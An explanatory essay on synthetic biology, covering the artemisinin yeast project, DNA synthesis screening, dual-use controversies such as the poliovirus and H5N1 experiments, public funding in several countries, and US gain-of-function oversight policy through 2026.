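# Governing synthetic biology: public investment, biosecurity oversight and what they imply for AI

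## What is synthetic biology, and what makes it dual-use?

Synthetic biology uses engineering methods to design and build genes, cells or organisms. Practitioners write new genetic instructions, or rewrite existing ones, and put them into living cells so that the cells make a medicine, detect a disease or produce a material. British policy documents mostly call it engineering biology. Governments pay for it in the hope of gaining new drugs, industries and military advantages. They also restrict it, because some of the methods that help a laboratory build a useful microbe could help someone build a dangerous one.

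Synthetic biology has no agreed boundary. Trump, Galaitsi and colleagues (2020) observe in *Building biosecurity for synthetic biology* that states and organisations can include or exclude a line of research depending on their goals and tolerance for risk. The field is especially hard to separate from older genetic engineering, because biologists have been moving chosen genes from one organism into another since 1973. According to Garner (2021), in *Principles of synthetic biology*, the newer field adds engineering practices: standard parts, modules that fit together, and open registries where laboratories worldwide share the parts' specifications.

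### From a design to a drug

DNA carries a cell's instructions as a long sequence of four chemical units, written A, C, G and T. A gene is a stretch of that sequence, and most genes specify a protein. Many proteins are enzymes, which carry out the cell's chemistry one step at a time. A designer can therefore add a set of genes that lets a cell make a chemical through a new series of reactions.

The malaria drug artemisinin is the usual example. It comes from a plant, sweet wormwood, and in 2002 the World Health Organization recommended it, in combination with a second drug, as the first treatment for uncomplicated malaria. Kung, Lund and colleagues (2018), who worked for Amyris, the company that developed an alternative source, report in *Approaches and Recent Developments for the Commercial Production of Semi-synthetic Artemisinin* that supply then fell short in some years and exceeded demand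 in others, and the price swung as a result. The plant takes 90 to 120 days to grow from seed. Chemists had learned to build the molecule from scratch, but the process cost too much for commercial use. In 2004 the Gates Foundation paid Jay Keasling's group at Berkeley to try another route, and Amyris, which grew out of that group, continued the work.

Their idea was to have baker's yeast make artemisinic acid, a late precursor of the drug. Synthetic biologists organise such a project as a Design–Build–Test–Learn cycle. They first choose the plant genes whose enzymes produce the acid and write out a DNA sequence that yeast can use. They obtain that DNA, insert it into the yeast and grow the yeast. Then they measure how much acid it makes, look for the step that limits the yield, and change the design for the next round. Once the yield is high enough, the yeast goes into industrial fermenters.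 Chemists then convert the acid into artemisinin, which is why the product is called semi-synthetic.

Amyris licensed the process to the drug company Sanofi, ultimately aiming, according to *Natural products and drug discovery*, to cut the cost to one dollar a dose. *Recent advances in the elucidation of enzymatic function in natural product biosynthesis* put production capacity at 50 to 60 tons a year around 2016, though capacity does not show how much was made or sold. The yeast has not displaced the plant: *A Systematic Review of Alternative Artemisinin Production Strategies* still treats semi-synthesis as an alternative source.

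Other groups have engineered yeast that makes spider silk for clothing, soil bacteria that supply cereal crops with nitrogen, and a leukaemia therapy that reprograms a patient's own immune cells. Garner cites a figure of about $7.8 billion for private and public investment in the industry in 2020.

### Buying DNA, or making it in-house

Many laboratories buy DNA from suppliers, which chemically make the sequence a customer sends them and ship it. In the mid-2000s, most of this trade was in short pieces called oligonucleotides, and gene-length pieces were a small part of it, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026). The supplier is perhaps the only party outside the customer's laboratory that knows both the sequence and who ordered it. It can therefore compare the order with known dangerous sequences and check the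 customer before shipping. This practice is called DNA synthesis screening. Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was among the first firms to adopt it, and did so voluntarily.

Many of its competitors did not, or did so only sometimes. In June 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* used an invented company name to order a fragment of the smallpox genome, which the supplier delivered to a house in London. The fragment was 78 letters long, from a genome of about 185,000, and the reporter had consulted scientists to minimize the hazard. The purchase exposed weak checks on orders and customers, but it did not give anyone the means to make smallpox.

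A benchtop synthesizer makes DNA in the user's own laboratory, so no outside firm sees the sequence or asks who ordered it. Any checks must therefore come from the company that sells the machine, the sellers of the chemicals it uses, or the institution that owns it. The Harvard biologist George Church proposed licensing instruments and reagents as early as 2004. In 2007, a group from the J. Craig Venter Institute, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the Center for Strategic and International Studies set out policy options for the owners of benchtop machines as well as for DNA suppliers and their customers.

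### Dual use, accident and misuse

Dual-use research is legitimate research whose results or methods someone could also use to do harm. In a much-cited case from February 2001, Australian scientists looking for a contraceptive to control mice reported that they had unexpectedly produced a lethal mousepox virus. They had no hostile purpose, but Harris points out in *Dual-Use Threats* that their results were also relevant to how a new and highly virulent pathogen might come about. The phrase "dual use dilemma" entered the American debate with a 2004 National Research Council report.

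Scholars disagree about how much the term "dual use" should cover. In *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022), Sam Weiss Evans argued that it should cover all research. He wrote that governments focus most of their oversight on listed pathogens and leave barely any for the areas where an unfamiliar threat is most likely to appear. But a committee cannot use a label that fits every experiment to decide which proposals to examine, and Imperiale and Casadevall complained in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (2015) that the term had already failed at that task. Evans grants that lists remain essential, so the disagreement is mostly about what to add to them.

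Policymakers distinguish biosafety, which means preventing accidental infection or release, from biosecurity, which means preventing the theft, diversion or deliberate misuse of biological materials and knowledge. Biosecurity in this sense took hold in the United States after someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and members of Congress in the autumn of 2001, killing five people and sickening seventeen others.

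The anthrax letters also show why one set of rules will not serve both safety and security. Suppose a technician catches the disease that her laboratory is studying for a vaccine. Better training, protective clothing and sealed cabinets might have prevented it, but these measures rely on the technician wanting them to work. The US Department of Justice attributed the anthrax letters to Bruce Ivins, who, as Trump and colleagues relate, drew on the resources of his own institution. Training and equipment offer little protection against a skilled insider who intends harm, so an institution also needs background checks, limits on who may enter, and colleagues who will report odd behaviour. The two aims can even conflict, because a safety officer wants everyone in the building to know what each freezer holds, while a security officer would rather that few people did.

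Harris describes a further difficulty for biosecurity. Guards can count and weigh many dangerous materials, but microbes multiply, so someone could take a sample too small to be missed and grow it into a large stock. Most of the agents of concern also occur in nature. The equipment has spread to many countries and to amateur workshops, and much of what matters is knowledge, which people share by email and in journals.

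In July 2002, an experiment weakened any remaining hope that governments could control access to the pathogens themselves. Eckard Wimmer's group at the State University of New York at Stony Brook reported that it had made infectious poliovirus from published sequence data and commercially supplied DNA, without starting from live virus. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had funded the work. Few virologists were surprised, since they had known the sequence since 1981. Epstein and colleagues explain that the policy debate shifted because nobody had needed a sample. Wimmer (2006), in *The test-tube synthesis of a chemical called poliovirus*, recalled that people condemned the work as irresponsible, scorned it as a stunt and hailed it as a milestone. In *H. Res. 514* (2002), eight members of the U.S. House of Representatives deplored the paper's publication, but the House took no further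 action on the resolution. Most bioterrorism experts doubted that terrorists had gained much, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Synthetic Poliovirus* (2002), because the work demanded great skill and poliovirus would make a poor weapon against a vaccinated population. The lasting concern was the trade in DNA. Shortly before the paper appeared, Integrated DNA Technologies, the firm that supplied the material, had written to the Department of Defense to suggest some oversight of the industry.

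### From promotion to prevention

A government that takes such a warning seriously still has to decide how far to hold the technology back. The political scientist Robert Paarlberg devised a four-position scale for this kind of choice while studying how developing countries treated genetically modified crops (*The Politics of Precaution*, 2001).

| Posture | Aim | What it means for safety review |
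|---|---|---|
| Promotional | Speed the technology's spread | Token screening or none |
| Permissive | Neither speed it nor slow it | Case-by-case review for demonstrated risks |
| Precautionary | Slow it without a ban | Case-by-case review that also counts scientific uncertainty against approval |
| Preventive | Block it | Regulators presume risk because the technique is new |

At a 2018 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance in Theory and Practice* (2018), R. Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison applied the scale to dual-use biology. Regulators at the promotional end, she explained, assume that a technology is safe and ask for special review only when a specific sign of hazard appears, while those at the preventive end assume that every technology is dangerous until someone proves it safe. Regulators between the two ends review each use without assuming either.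 The starting assumption largely determines how soon a product reaches the market or a method reaches the laboratory.

A government can hold different positions on a technology in different policy areas. Paarlberg scored each country separately on intellectual property, biosafety, trade, food safety and public research spending. Around 2000, Brazil and India both spent public money on developing genetically modified crops while their biosafety authorities withheld permission to plant them. He also counted choices that nobody had consciously made, because a government that leaves its old rules unchanged when a new technology arrives has in effect accepted it. By that reasoning, a country with no rule on benchtop synthesizers has a permissive policy towards them.

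But none of the five areas in Paarlberg's scale covers deliberate misuse. He built it for crops, where the worry was unintended damage to health or the environment. Anyone who applies it to synthetic biology also has to score biosecurity, and a country may be strict about accidents and lax about misuse, or the reverse.

### Four instruments

Charo preferred to think of governance as an "ecosystem" that includes journals, universities, patent holders and private funders as well as states. Governments rely mainly on funding conditions, binding law, voluntary standards and treaties. These tools differ in whom they bind and what happens to those who ignore them.

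A funding condition binds only those who accept public money, and the funder enforces it by withdrawing the money. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, used these conditions to govern genetic engineering in the mid-1970s. Such conditions give an agency real power over university laboratories, but Trump and colleagues note that much synthetic biology now proceeds without NIH funding, approval or even awareness, and the agency does not oversee research in other countries.

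Binding law carries penalties and applies even to people who take no public money. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to acquire, engineer or synthesize the smallpox virus without authorization, with a prison term of 25 years to life. The law immediately caused problems because it defined the virus by its genetic similarity to smallpox, a definition that arguably included the related virus used as the smallpox vaccine. DNA manufacturers feared that by filling an ordinary order they might unknowingly help commit a serious felony. Two years later the government's expert panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, recommended repealing the law.

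Voluntary standards avoid that rigidity. When American officials considered the screening of DNA orders in 2007, they chose guidance over legislation because they could revise guidance as the science changed and would not need a new regulatory apparatus. Companies cooperated partly to head off badly drafted laws. By 2020 most DNA synthesis companies belonged to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members screened orders and customers at their own expense. No law required screening, so companies outside the consortium could legally skip it.

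Treaties bind states, which then have to pass laws that bind their own citizens. The central treaty here is the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975. It bans any biological agent or toxin that a state cannot justify, in type and quantity, by a peaceful purpose such as preventing disease. Because the ban depends on purpose rather than a list of organisms, it also covers organisms that nobody could have made when the treaty was signed in 1972. Charo observed that the same wording leaves it unclear which defensive research a state may do. The convention also has no formal means of verifying that parties comply.

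Governments can also combine these instruments. The advisory board that wanted the smallpox law repealed also recommended in 2006 that the federal government require its research grant holders to buy DNA from suppliers that meet common screening standards. Under this rule, customers spending private money could still buy anywhere.

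## How much do governments invest in synthetic biology, and why?

Funding conditions apply only to research that a government pays for, so public budgets partly determine how much of synthetic biology a government can steer without passing a law. Few governments publish a figure for synthetic biology alone. Most announce a total for biotechnology, which includes ordinary drug development and crop breeding, and some announce money that no legislature has yet provided.

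In the United States, Congress normally passes an authorization law, which permits a programme and may cap its cost, and then an appropriation law, which provides the money. An office that Congress has authorized may therefore have no budget.

### The sums on paper

| Announced or begun | Government | Sum | Status | Period | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | European Union | Up to €1 billion | Authorized | 2021–2031 | Bio-based products, with or without engineered organisms |
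| May 2022 | China | No total published | Plan | 2021–2025 | The whole bioeconomy |
| September 2022 | United States | More than $2 billion | Announced by agencies | Five years for the largest item | Biotechnology and biomanufacturing |
| December 2023 | United Kingdom | £2 billion | Pledged by ministers | Ten years | Engineering biology |
| February 2024 | United Kingdom | £100 million | Awarded to research groups | Up to five years | Engineering biology |
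| September 2024 | India | 91.97 billion rupees (about $1.1 billion) | Approved by the cabinet | April 2021 to March 2026 | All biotechnology |
| 2025 | South Korea | 126.3 billion won (about $90 million) | Approved project | 2025–2029 | A national synthetic biology facility |
| April 2025 | United States | $15.142 billion | Proposed by a congressional commission | Five years | All emerging biotechnology |

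The European sum is the public half of the funding for Circular Bio-based Europe, a partnership in which industry is to contribute the rest. The partnership supports materials and chemicals made from plants and waste, and many of its projects need no engineered organism. India's cabinet approved the five-year Bio-RIDE scheme three and a half years into its term. The scheme also absorbed two older programmes, so much of the headline figure must have been existing funding. South Korea's programme has the smallest budget of the national programmes but comes closest to synthetic biology proper. It pays for a biofoundry, a laboratory in which robots carry out much of the Design–Build–Test–Learn cycle.

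Headline totals mislead because programmes differ in duration as well as scope. The American proposal of $15.142 billion over five years averages $3.03 billion a year. Britain's £2 billion over ten years averages £200 million a year, or about $250 million at the exchange rate of late 2023. The American total is about six times the British one, but the yearly figure is about twelve times as large. The United States has about five times as many people, so its yearly figure per person is about 2.4 times Britain's. This comparison is still inexact, because the American figure is a request for a package that extends to high-school teaching, while the British figure is a pledge for an engineering biology programme.

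### The United States: a large request and a partial response

In September 2022 President Biden signed an executive order to expand American biomanufacturing, the use of living cells or their enzymes to make goods in quantity. Two days later the White House announced more than $2 billion of agency spending. The Defense Department accounted for over half, with $1 billion over five years to help build domestic plants and $200 million to protect them against biological and cyber threats. President Trump rescinded the order in March 2025. That ended its instructions to agencies but could not by itself withdraw money that Congress had appropriated.

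A month later, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Congress had created in 2021, made a much larger request. In *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (2025), its eleven members, including four sitting legislators from both parties, unanimously called for at least $15 billion over five years. They made 49 recommendations and priced each one.

Of the proposed $15 billion, $5 billion would go to the single research challenge of making biology predictable enough to engineer reliably. Another $2 billion or so would pay for biological data and automated laboratories, $1.2 billion for research centres within the national laboratories, and just over $1 billion for a fund that invests in start-ups. About $1.2 billion of the total would pass through the Defense Department, according to Breaking Defense's *Congressional biotech commission calls for $15B over 5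 years* (2025). That money would pay for things such as factories for military supplies, guaranteed purchases and war games.

Sixteen recommendations are priced at zero, including a ban on certain Chinese suppliers and limits on American investment in Chinese biotechnology. That figure covers only federal spending, and companies that have to replace a cheap Chinese contractor will also have costs.

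Congress has taken up the recommendations piecemeal, mostly through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy. Goodwin's *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE* (2025) traces the Defense Department biotechnology programmes in the 2026 act to the Commission's work. Giordano (2025), in *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA*, counted 17 new biotechnology provisions. They set up a management office that reports to the Deputy Secretary of Defense, require the department to write a biotechnology strategy, authorize research on biomanufacturing, and provide for guidelines on ethical use.

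The same act contains the BIOSECURE Act, a procurement ban aimed mainly at Chinese firms. According to Arnold & Porter's *The BIOSECURE Act Becomes Law In The United States* (2026), federal agencies may not buy equipment or services from a listed "biotechnology company of concern", or contract with anyone who uses such a company's products to perform the contract. President Trump signed the act on 18 December 2025, but the ban did not take effect immediately, and the White House budget office had until December 2026 to publish the list.

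Congress also had to keep the ban from disrupting the supply of medicines. Drug makers normally need a supply agreement with the Department of Veterans Affairs to take part in the rebate programme for Medicaid, which serves poorer patients. Goodwin describes an exemption for manufacturers that offer to sign an agreement but cannot because of the new restrictions.

Progress on the Commission's recommendations has been uneven. As of 1 June 2026, NSCEB (2026) counted 36 recommendations on which either chamber had taken bipartisan action, and 26 provisions signed into law. Two months later, NSCEB (2026) counted 40 recommendations with bipartisan action, but still 26 provisions signed into law. A provision counts even if it reflects only part of a recommendation, so the tally does not mean that 26 of the 49 recommendations have been enacted, and it does not measure funding. The Commission's first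 recommendation, a coordination office in the White House, was still a proposal in August 2026.

The Commission had asked for a network of "cloud laboratories", which researchers operate remotely, and estimated its cost at $80 million over five years. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research across the sciences, later announced a $400 million investment in such a network.

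As of the latest reports, Congress had not finished the 2027 defence act. According to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), the House passed its version in July 2026, but the full Senate had not passed one by mid-November. Staff from both chambers began negotiating a joint text in September, and a floor vote looked unlikely before December. The main obstacles were the overall level of defence spending and the conflict with Iran, neither of which concerns biology. Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported that the spending totals were still unsettled in the last weeks of that Congress.

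The committee versions would offer prizes for biotechnology research and open an existing industrial fund to biomanufacturers. They would also order a review of whether military product specifications put biological materials at a disadvantage. House members submitted many larger items as amendments, though submission does not guarantee adoption. NSCEB's *Biotech Amendments in the FY27 NDAA Process* lists thirteen, including the coordination office and the investment fund. National Law Review (2026) reported that two of the thirteen, on protecting biological data and facilities as critical infrastructure, reappeared as separate bills in September.

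### Research cuts in the same budget season

While Congress considered how to add money for biotechnology, it also considered cuts to the agencies that fund the underlying science. The White House asked for $3.9 billion for the NSF in 2026, less than half its previous budget. According to the Biophysical Society's *BPS in the Beltway* (2025), the House proposed $7 billion, a cut of 22.74 per cent, and the Senate $9 billion, a cut of 0.66 per cent. Congress eventually provided $8.75 billion.

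Under the House figure, the NSF would have lost about $2.1 billion in one year, roughly two-thirds of the $3 billion or so that the Commission's whole programme would have added annually. The comparison is loose, because the NSF also funds astronomy, computing and much else. Still, the Commission had complained that federal research spending had fallen from nearly 2 per cent of national output in the 1960s to 0.6 per cent, and that agencies had become less willing to back projects that might fail. A new investment fund for start-ups would do little for the university laboratories where many start-ups begin.

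### Britain: from roadmap to vision

Britain started earlier and has focused its programme more narrowly on synthetic biology. *A Synthetic Biology Roadmap for the UK*, published in 2012, recommended a network of research centres, help for companies bringing products to market, and a leadership council to bring together scientists, industry and government. Britain then set up the council and six university research centres. In its 2016 strategic plan, the council set a target of a £10 billion British market by 2030.

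In December 2023 the British government published its *National Vision for Engineering Biology*, which replaced the term "synthetic biology" with "engineering biology" and promised £2 billion over ten years. Two months later the government announced £100 million for six research hubs and 22 smaller projects, or 5 per cent of the pledge. The rest depends on later spending reviews, in which the Treasury sets departmental budgets for a few years at a time, and a general election in July 2024 brought in a different government. In *Don't Fail to Scale* (January 2025), a House of Lords committee was more concerned with the stage after research, when British companies look for capital to grow.

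### China: clear priorities, unclear sums

China's five-year plans show the direction of its policy more clearly than how much the government spends. According to NSCEB, the government designated biotechnology a "strategic emerging industry" in 2011 and backed it with finance, subsidies and diplomatic support. In May 2022 the planning ministry issued the country's first five-year plan devoted to the bioeconomy. In October 2025 the Communist Party's proposals for the 2026–2030 plan included biomanufacturing among the industries that should drive future growth.

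None of this gives a national total for China, because ministries, provinces, cities and state-backed investment funds all contribute, and a city may offer land or cheap loans instead of a grant. *Biotech booms in China* (Ellis, Nature, 2018) cites an estimate that all levels of government had put more than $100 billion into the life sciences. That figure has no clear starting date and covers far more than synthetic biology, so it can't be compared with the yearly British or American figures.

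The Commission's figures do not show how much the Chinese government spends. It cites a 400-fold rise in Chinese biopharmaceutical research spending over a decade, but without the starting amount we can't tell how large that spending became, and the figure does not separate public from private money. It also reports that the market value of Chinese biotechnology firms grew 100-fold between 2016 and 2021, to $300 billion, but investors set that value, and it can fall as quickly as it rose. The evidence supports the claim that China has been spending heavily for a long time, but it does not show how much the United States would have to spend to match it.

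### Growth, health and supply chains

Governments give broadly similar reasons for investing in synthetic biology, of which the economic forecasts are the least reliable. NSCEB repeats an estimate that by the end of the decade manufacturers will use biological methods extensively in more than a third of traditional industries, representing nearly $30 trillion in value. That figure is the value of the industries that might adopt the methods, not the extra wealth the methods would create. The methods may also fail to replace existing ones even after they reach industrial scale, as happened when engineered yeast produced semi-synthetic artemisinin but did not displace the plant as a source.

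The medical case has firmer examples. In 2023 American regulators approved the first gene therapies for sickle cell disease, which affects about 100,000 Americans. Private companies will pay to develop a treatment with a large market, but they have less reason to fund shared data, measurement standards or pilot plants that competitors could also use, so public money is easier to justify for those.

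Supply-chain figures should be compared with care because they measure different stages of production. China controls the raw or starting materials for 94 per cent of amoxicillin, a common antibiotic, and 70 per cent of acetaminophen (paracetamol), according to Mondaq's *Biotechnology And National Security*. Yet NSCEB puts China's share of American imports of active drug ingredients at no more than 28 per cent in any year from 2014 to 2022. These figures can both be true, since a factory in India may make the active ingredient from Chinese materials. The Commission also cites a 2024 industry survey in which 79 per cent of American biopharmaceutical companies relied on Chinese contractors for at least some of their manufacturing. To reduce this dependence, the American government would have to build or find replacement capacity, which a purchasing ban alone doesn't provide.

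### Does rivalry leave room for restraint?

American officials emphasize competition with China more than any other reason for investing. NSCEB says that China made biotechnology a priority twenty years ago and that the United States has about three years to respond. The Commission warns that if China reaches the decisive breakthrough first, America "will never catch up". It therefore recommends speeding up American work and slowing China's. Its chair, Senator Todd Young, made the financial case to Breaking Defense by comparing biotechnology with semiconductors, arguing that rebuilding a lost industry costs far more than supporting one that still exists.

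Even if all this is true, a rule that slows an American laboratory does not necessarily hand the lead to China. That would require a first mover to keep its advantage, and the Commission's own evidence suggests otherwise. In 2010 American researchers published 45 per cent of the most highly cited papers in synthetic biology and Chinese researchers 13 per cent. By 2023 America's share had fallen to 7 per cent and China's had risen to 60 per cent. Citations are a poor guide to industrial strength, but the reversal shows that a country far behind in research can overtake the leader in little more than a decade. The Commission also says that the United States nearly lost advanced chip production and then recovered it.

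The size of China's lead, where it has one, is also in dispute. The Commission says that the United States is "falling behind in key areas", but the same report says that the country still holds the global lead. Respondents to a 2026 survey cited in the Commission's July newsletter saw China as the clear leader in two of six areas, clinical development and supply chains. Delay could still hurt the United States, particularly in manufacturing, where customers become dependent on a supplier. But that is a weaker premise than permanent defeat, and it leaves room to weigh the drawbacks of a safety rule against the harm it might prevent.

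That cost varies greatly between rules. A company may lose its market during a long review of a harmless industrial enzyme. A ban on making viruses more transmissible blocks no comparable product, and a country without one exposes its own population first. NSCEB similarly would exempt familiar products from regulation it considers unnecessary, but would license high-containment laboratories and enforce the screening of DNA orders. It mainly criticizes American biosecurity for dividing the work among too many agencies that take too long, noting that they took 13 years to update their guidance on DNA screening.

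NSCEB recommends working with China "where prudent" on standards for biosafety and biosecurity, although it accuses Beijing of withholding information and samples early in the COVID-19 pandemic. China has had a biosecurity law since 2020, which NSCEB sees largely as an extension of state control over research.

The Cold War offers evidence for both sides. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969 without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Soviet Union later joined the treaty banning them but secretly built a weapons programme that, by NSCEB's account, could produce more than 5,000 tons of anthrax a year by 1987. Even so, the United States gave up little that it needed, because it had nuclear weapons to deter an attack and kept its defensive research. The episode supports unilateral restraint when a country can do without what it gives up, but it also shows the risk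 of relying on a rival's promise without a way to check it.

### The share for biosecurity

NSCEB's table assigns $1.04 billion, or about $208 million a year, to "safe, secure, and responsible" research and innovation. That is 6.9 per cent of the total, and a rough measure of how much a programme to promote biotechnology sets aside for safety. The line combines biosafety, biosecurity and responsible innovation, so the part for preventing deliberate misuse must be smaller, though the Commission does not say by how much. The money would support a new body, probably in the Commerce Department, that would test for weaknesses, pay for safety tools, let people report mistakes without blame, and take over policies that several agencies now share.

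The Defense Department's 2022 package set aside a higher proportion for security, $200 million of $1.2 billion, or about 17 per cent. But that money was for protecting factories, including their computer systems, and would not have paid for reviews of risky experiments at universities.

Britain does not publish how much of its £2 billion pledge for engineering biology goes to biosecurity. Its *Biological Security Strategy* of 2023 cites about £1.5 billion a year of government spending, several times the yearly sum for engineering biology. This comparison has little value, because the strategy also covers natural epidemics and diseases of animals and plants. No biosecurity share is published for the Chinese, Indian, South Korean and European programmes either.

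American officials do not have a reliable total for federal spending on biotechnology. The 2022 executive order told the White House budget office to add up what agencies spent. In 2026 House appropriators asked the same office again for a total, and for an account of gaps and overlaps in product regulation. In September 2026 the chairs of the House science committee and its oversight panel wrote to the Energy Department, the NIH and the NSF. According to National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026), they asked how each agency was promoting American leadership while guarding against biosecurity risks, and whether it had carried out the Commission's recommendations.

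## How does the United States restrict the research it funds?

The United States restricts risky biology research mainly by attaching conditions to research grants. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which has the force of law. It controls who may possess, use or transfer certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, known as select agents, no matter who pays for the work.

The argument over grants has centred on gain-of-function research, in which scientists alter an organism to give it a new or stronger trait. The dispute concerns the small part of this work that could make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. Officials have struggled to define that part. According to Gounder (2026), in *Fauci hearing fact-check*, they rewrote the definition six times in thirteen years.

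### From the Fink report to the bird flu papers

In 2004, the National Research Council made an early attempt to identify which biological research could be dangerous if misused. Its report brought the phrase "dual use dilemma" into the American debate, and biologists still call it the Fink report after the committee's chair, Gerald Fink, a geneticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The mousepox and poliovirus experiments had shown that scientists could plan, fund and publish such work without anyone being responsible for considering how others might misuse it. The committee named seven kinds of experiment that it thought deserved closer review in advance, including work that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to transmit.

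The report recommended that universities' existing biosafety committees check proposals against the list, with a national board to advise them. The government set up the board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, but did not require anyone to do the checks. *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (Wain-Hobson, 2026), a virologist's essay in favour of strict controls, calls the report "excellent yet neglected".

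The neglect became a public problem in late 2011. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had each altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as stand-ins for people in respiratory disease research. H5N1 does not spread easily among people, but it has killed about half of those with confirmed infections. The NIH had helped pay for both projects. Serious review of the security risk began only after the groups submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

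In December 2011 the advisory board recommended that the journals publish the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The following month, 39 influenza researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced a 60-day pause on such experiments so that governments and scientists could discuss them. They extended the pause to about a year. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full that spring and summer.

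Scientists still disagree about the benefits of the two H5N1 papers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, reviewed the literature on this kind of work in *High Risk Research* (2026). Some sources say the papers identified the sorts of change that could let H5N1 spread among people, which tells health agencies what to watch for. Others object that the work did not lead directly to any approved vaccine or drug. By the time the board had to decide, the experiments were over and the reviewers had read the results, so it could only recommend how much to publish.

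### Moving the review earlier

Officials responded by moving the check earlier. Under a policy of March 2012, federal agencies had to review the research they funded for projects that combined one of 15 listed agents and toxins with one of seven worrying effects. A companion policy in September 2014 gave universities the same task, because officials reasoned that an institution learns of a change in an experiment sooner than a funder does. Each institution that worked with the listed agents had to set up a review committee and write plans to reduce the risks.

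The list made the rule easy to apply, but it left gaps. For example, it did not include the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS, so the policy would not have covered a project that made one of them more transmissible.

A series of accidents in the summer of 2014 raised separate doubts about whether even the best laboratories could contain their pathogens. Staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to live anthrax, another of the agency's laboratories shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and workers on the NIH campus found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room. None of these accidents arose from a gain-of-function experiment, but if federal laboratories could lose track of existing pathogens, they might also lose an enhanced one. In October 2014 the White House stopped new funding for research that it expected to make influenza, SARS or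 MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful.

The pause lasted three years and applied to certain viruses and types of experiment, without comparing the merits of individual projects. In 2016 the advisory board concluded that only a small subset of gain-of-function research needed extra oversight. The 2017 framework, which replaced the pause, put that advice into practice. When the NIH wanted to fund work likely to create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic, it had to refer the project to a panel at its parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS). The panel weighed the risks against the benefits before the NIH could fund the project.

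### Four projects in seven years

According to GAO, the NIH had referred only four projects to that panel by July 2025. Three became acceptable for funding after the researchers changed them or dropped some of the work, and the department did not fund the fourth. Over much of the same period, the NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved agents on the dual-use list.

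There may have been only four referrals because such research is rare, because the people screening proposals missed some of it, or because scientists avoided it to prevent delays. The last explanation is plausible, since the NIH's infectious disease institute allowed applicants to remove or modify the flagged part of a project instead of having it sent up for review.

In 2023, GAO complained that HHS lacked standard terms for deciding which projects to refer, and that the public knew too little about who sat on the panel and how it applied its criteria. By December 2025, HHS had acted on neither point, nor on an older recommendation that one federal body assess the combined risk from all high-containment laboratories, including privately funded ones. In its 2026 report, GAO also asked HHS to publish the outcomes of its risk reviews, including how many projects it turned down. Some of that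 information was already in reports that agencies sent to the White House.

By the early 2020s, universities had to follow one set of rules for dual-use research and another for enhanced pandemic pathogens, and both left out a good deal. In May 2024 the Biden administration replaced the 2012, 2014 and 2017 documents with one combined policy, *USG Policy Oversight DURC PEPP*, from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. It covered many more agents. COGR, an association of research universities, warned its members that the change "vastly expands" what they must review and places substantial new burdens on scientists and administrators.

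The day before the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to replace it. His health officials thought the existing controls were far too weak. Reason (2025) reported that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and the NIH director, Jay Bhattacharya, had both said that gain-of-function research in Wuhan produced the virus behind COVID-19. The evidence for that is contested. None of the literature that GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, and seven of the eight experts it interviewed knew of none. The eighth considered the case against the Wuhan research proven "beyond a reasonable doubt".

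New restrictions were due within a few months under the order, but the White House took more than fourteen months to issue them. In the meantime, the NIH suspended funding for the projects it had flagged, so the second pause began before anyone had settled the definition needed to end it.

### What the 2026 policy bans

The White House dated the new policy 20 July 2026 and released it eight days later. The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) drops the list of pathogens and starts from what an experiment might do. It applies to any microbe, toxin or infectious material that can harm people, animals, plants, food supplies or the environment, and it sets out seven outcomes:

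- making the agent more harmful, which includes creating a mirror organism;
- weakening immunity to it or the vaccines against it;
- making it resist treatment or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects;
- making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that has been eradicated or has died out.

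These are nearly the same seven effects that officials listed in 2012, but they now apply to all agents instead of 15. The ban covers a project only if it could also have "significant negative societal consequences", such as an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals or a crop disease that closes export markets. Without that condition, the ban would cover much ordinary laboratory work, since even adapting a mild virus to grow in mice changes the hosts it infects.

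| Type of research | Test | Federal money |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function | Seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving a listed outcome, with possible serious harm to society | Banned |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function | "Could potentially result" in a listed outcome, with possible serious harm to society | Allowed after independent review |
| Work involving entities of concern | Takes place in a country of concern, or abroad under an institution or person of concern | Banned |
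| Other risky international work | Could threaten health, safety or security, in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after a risk assessment |

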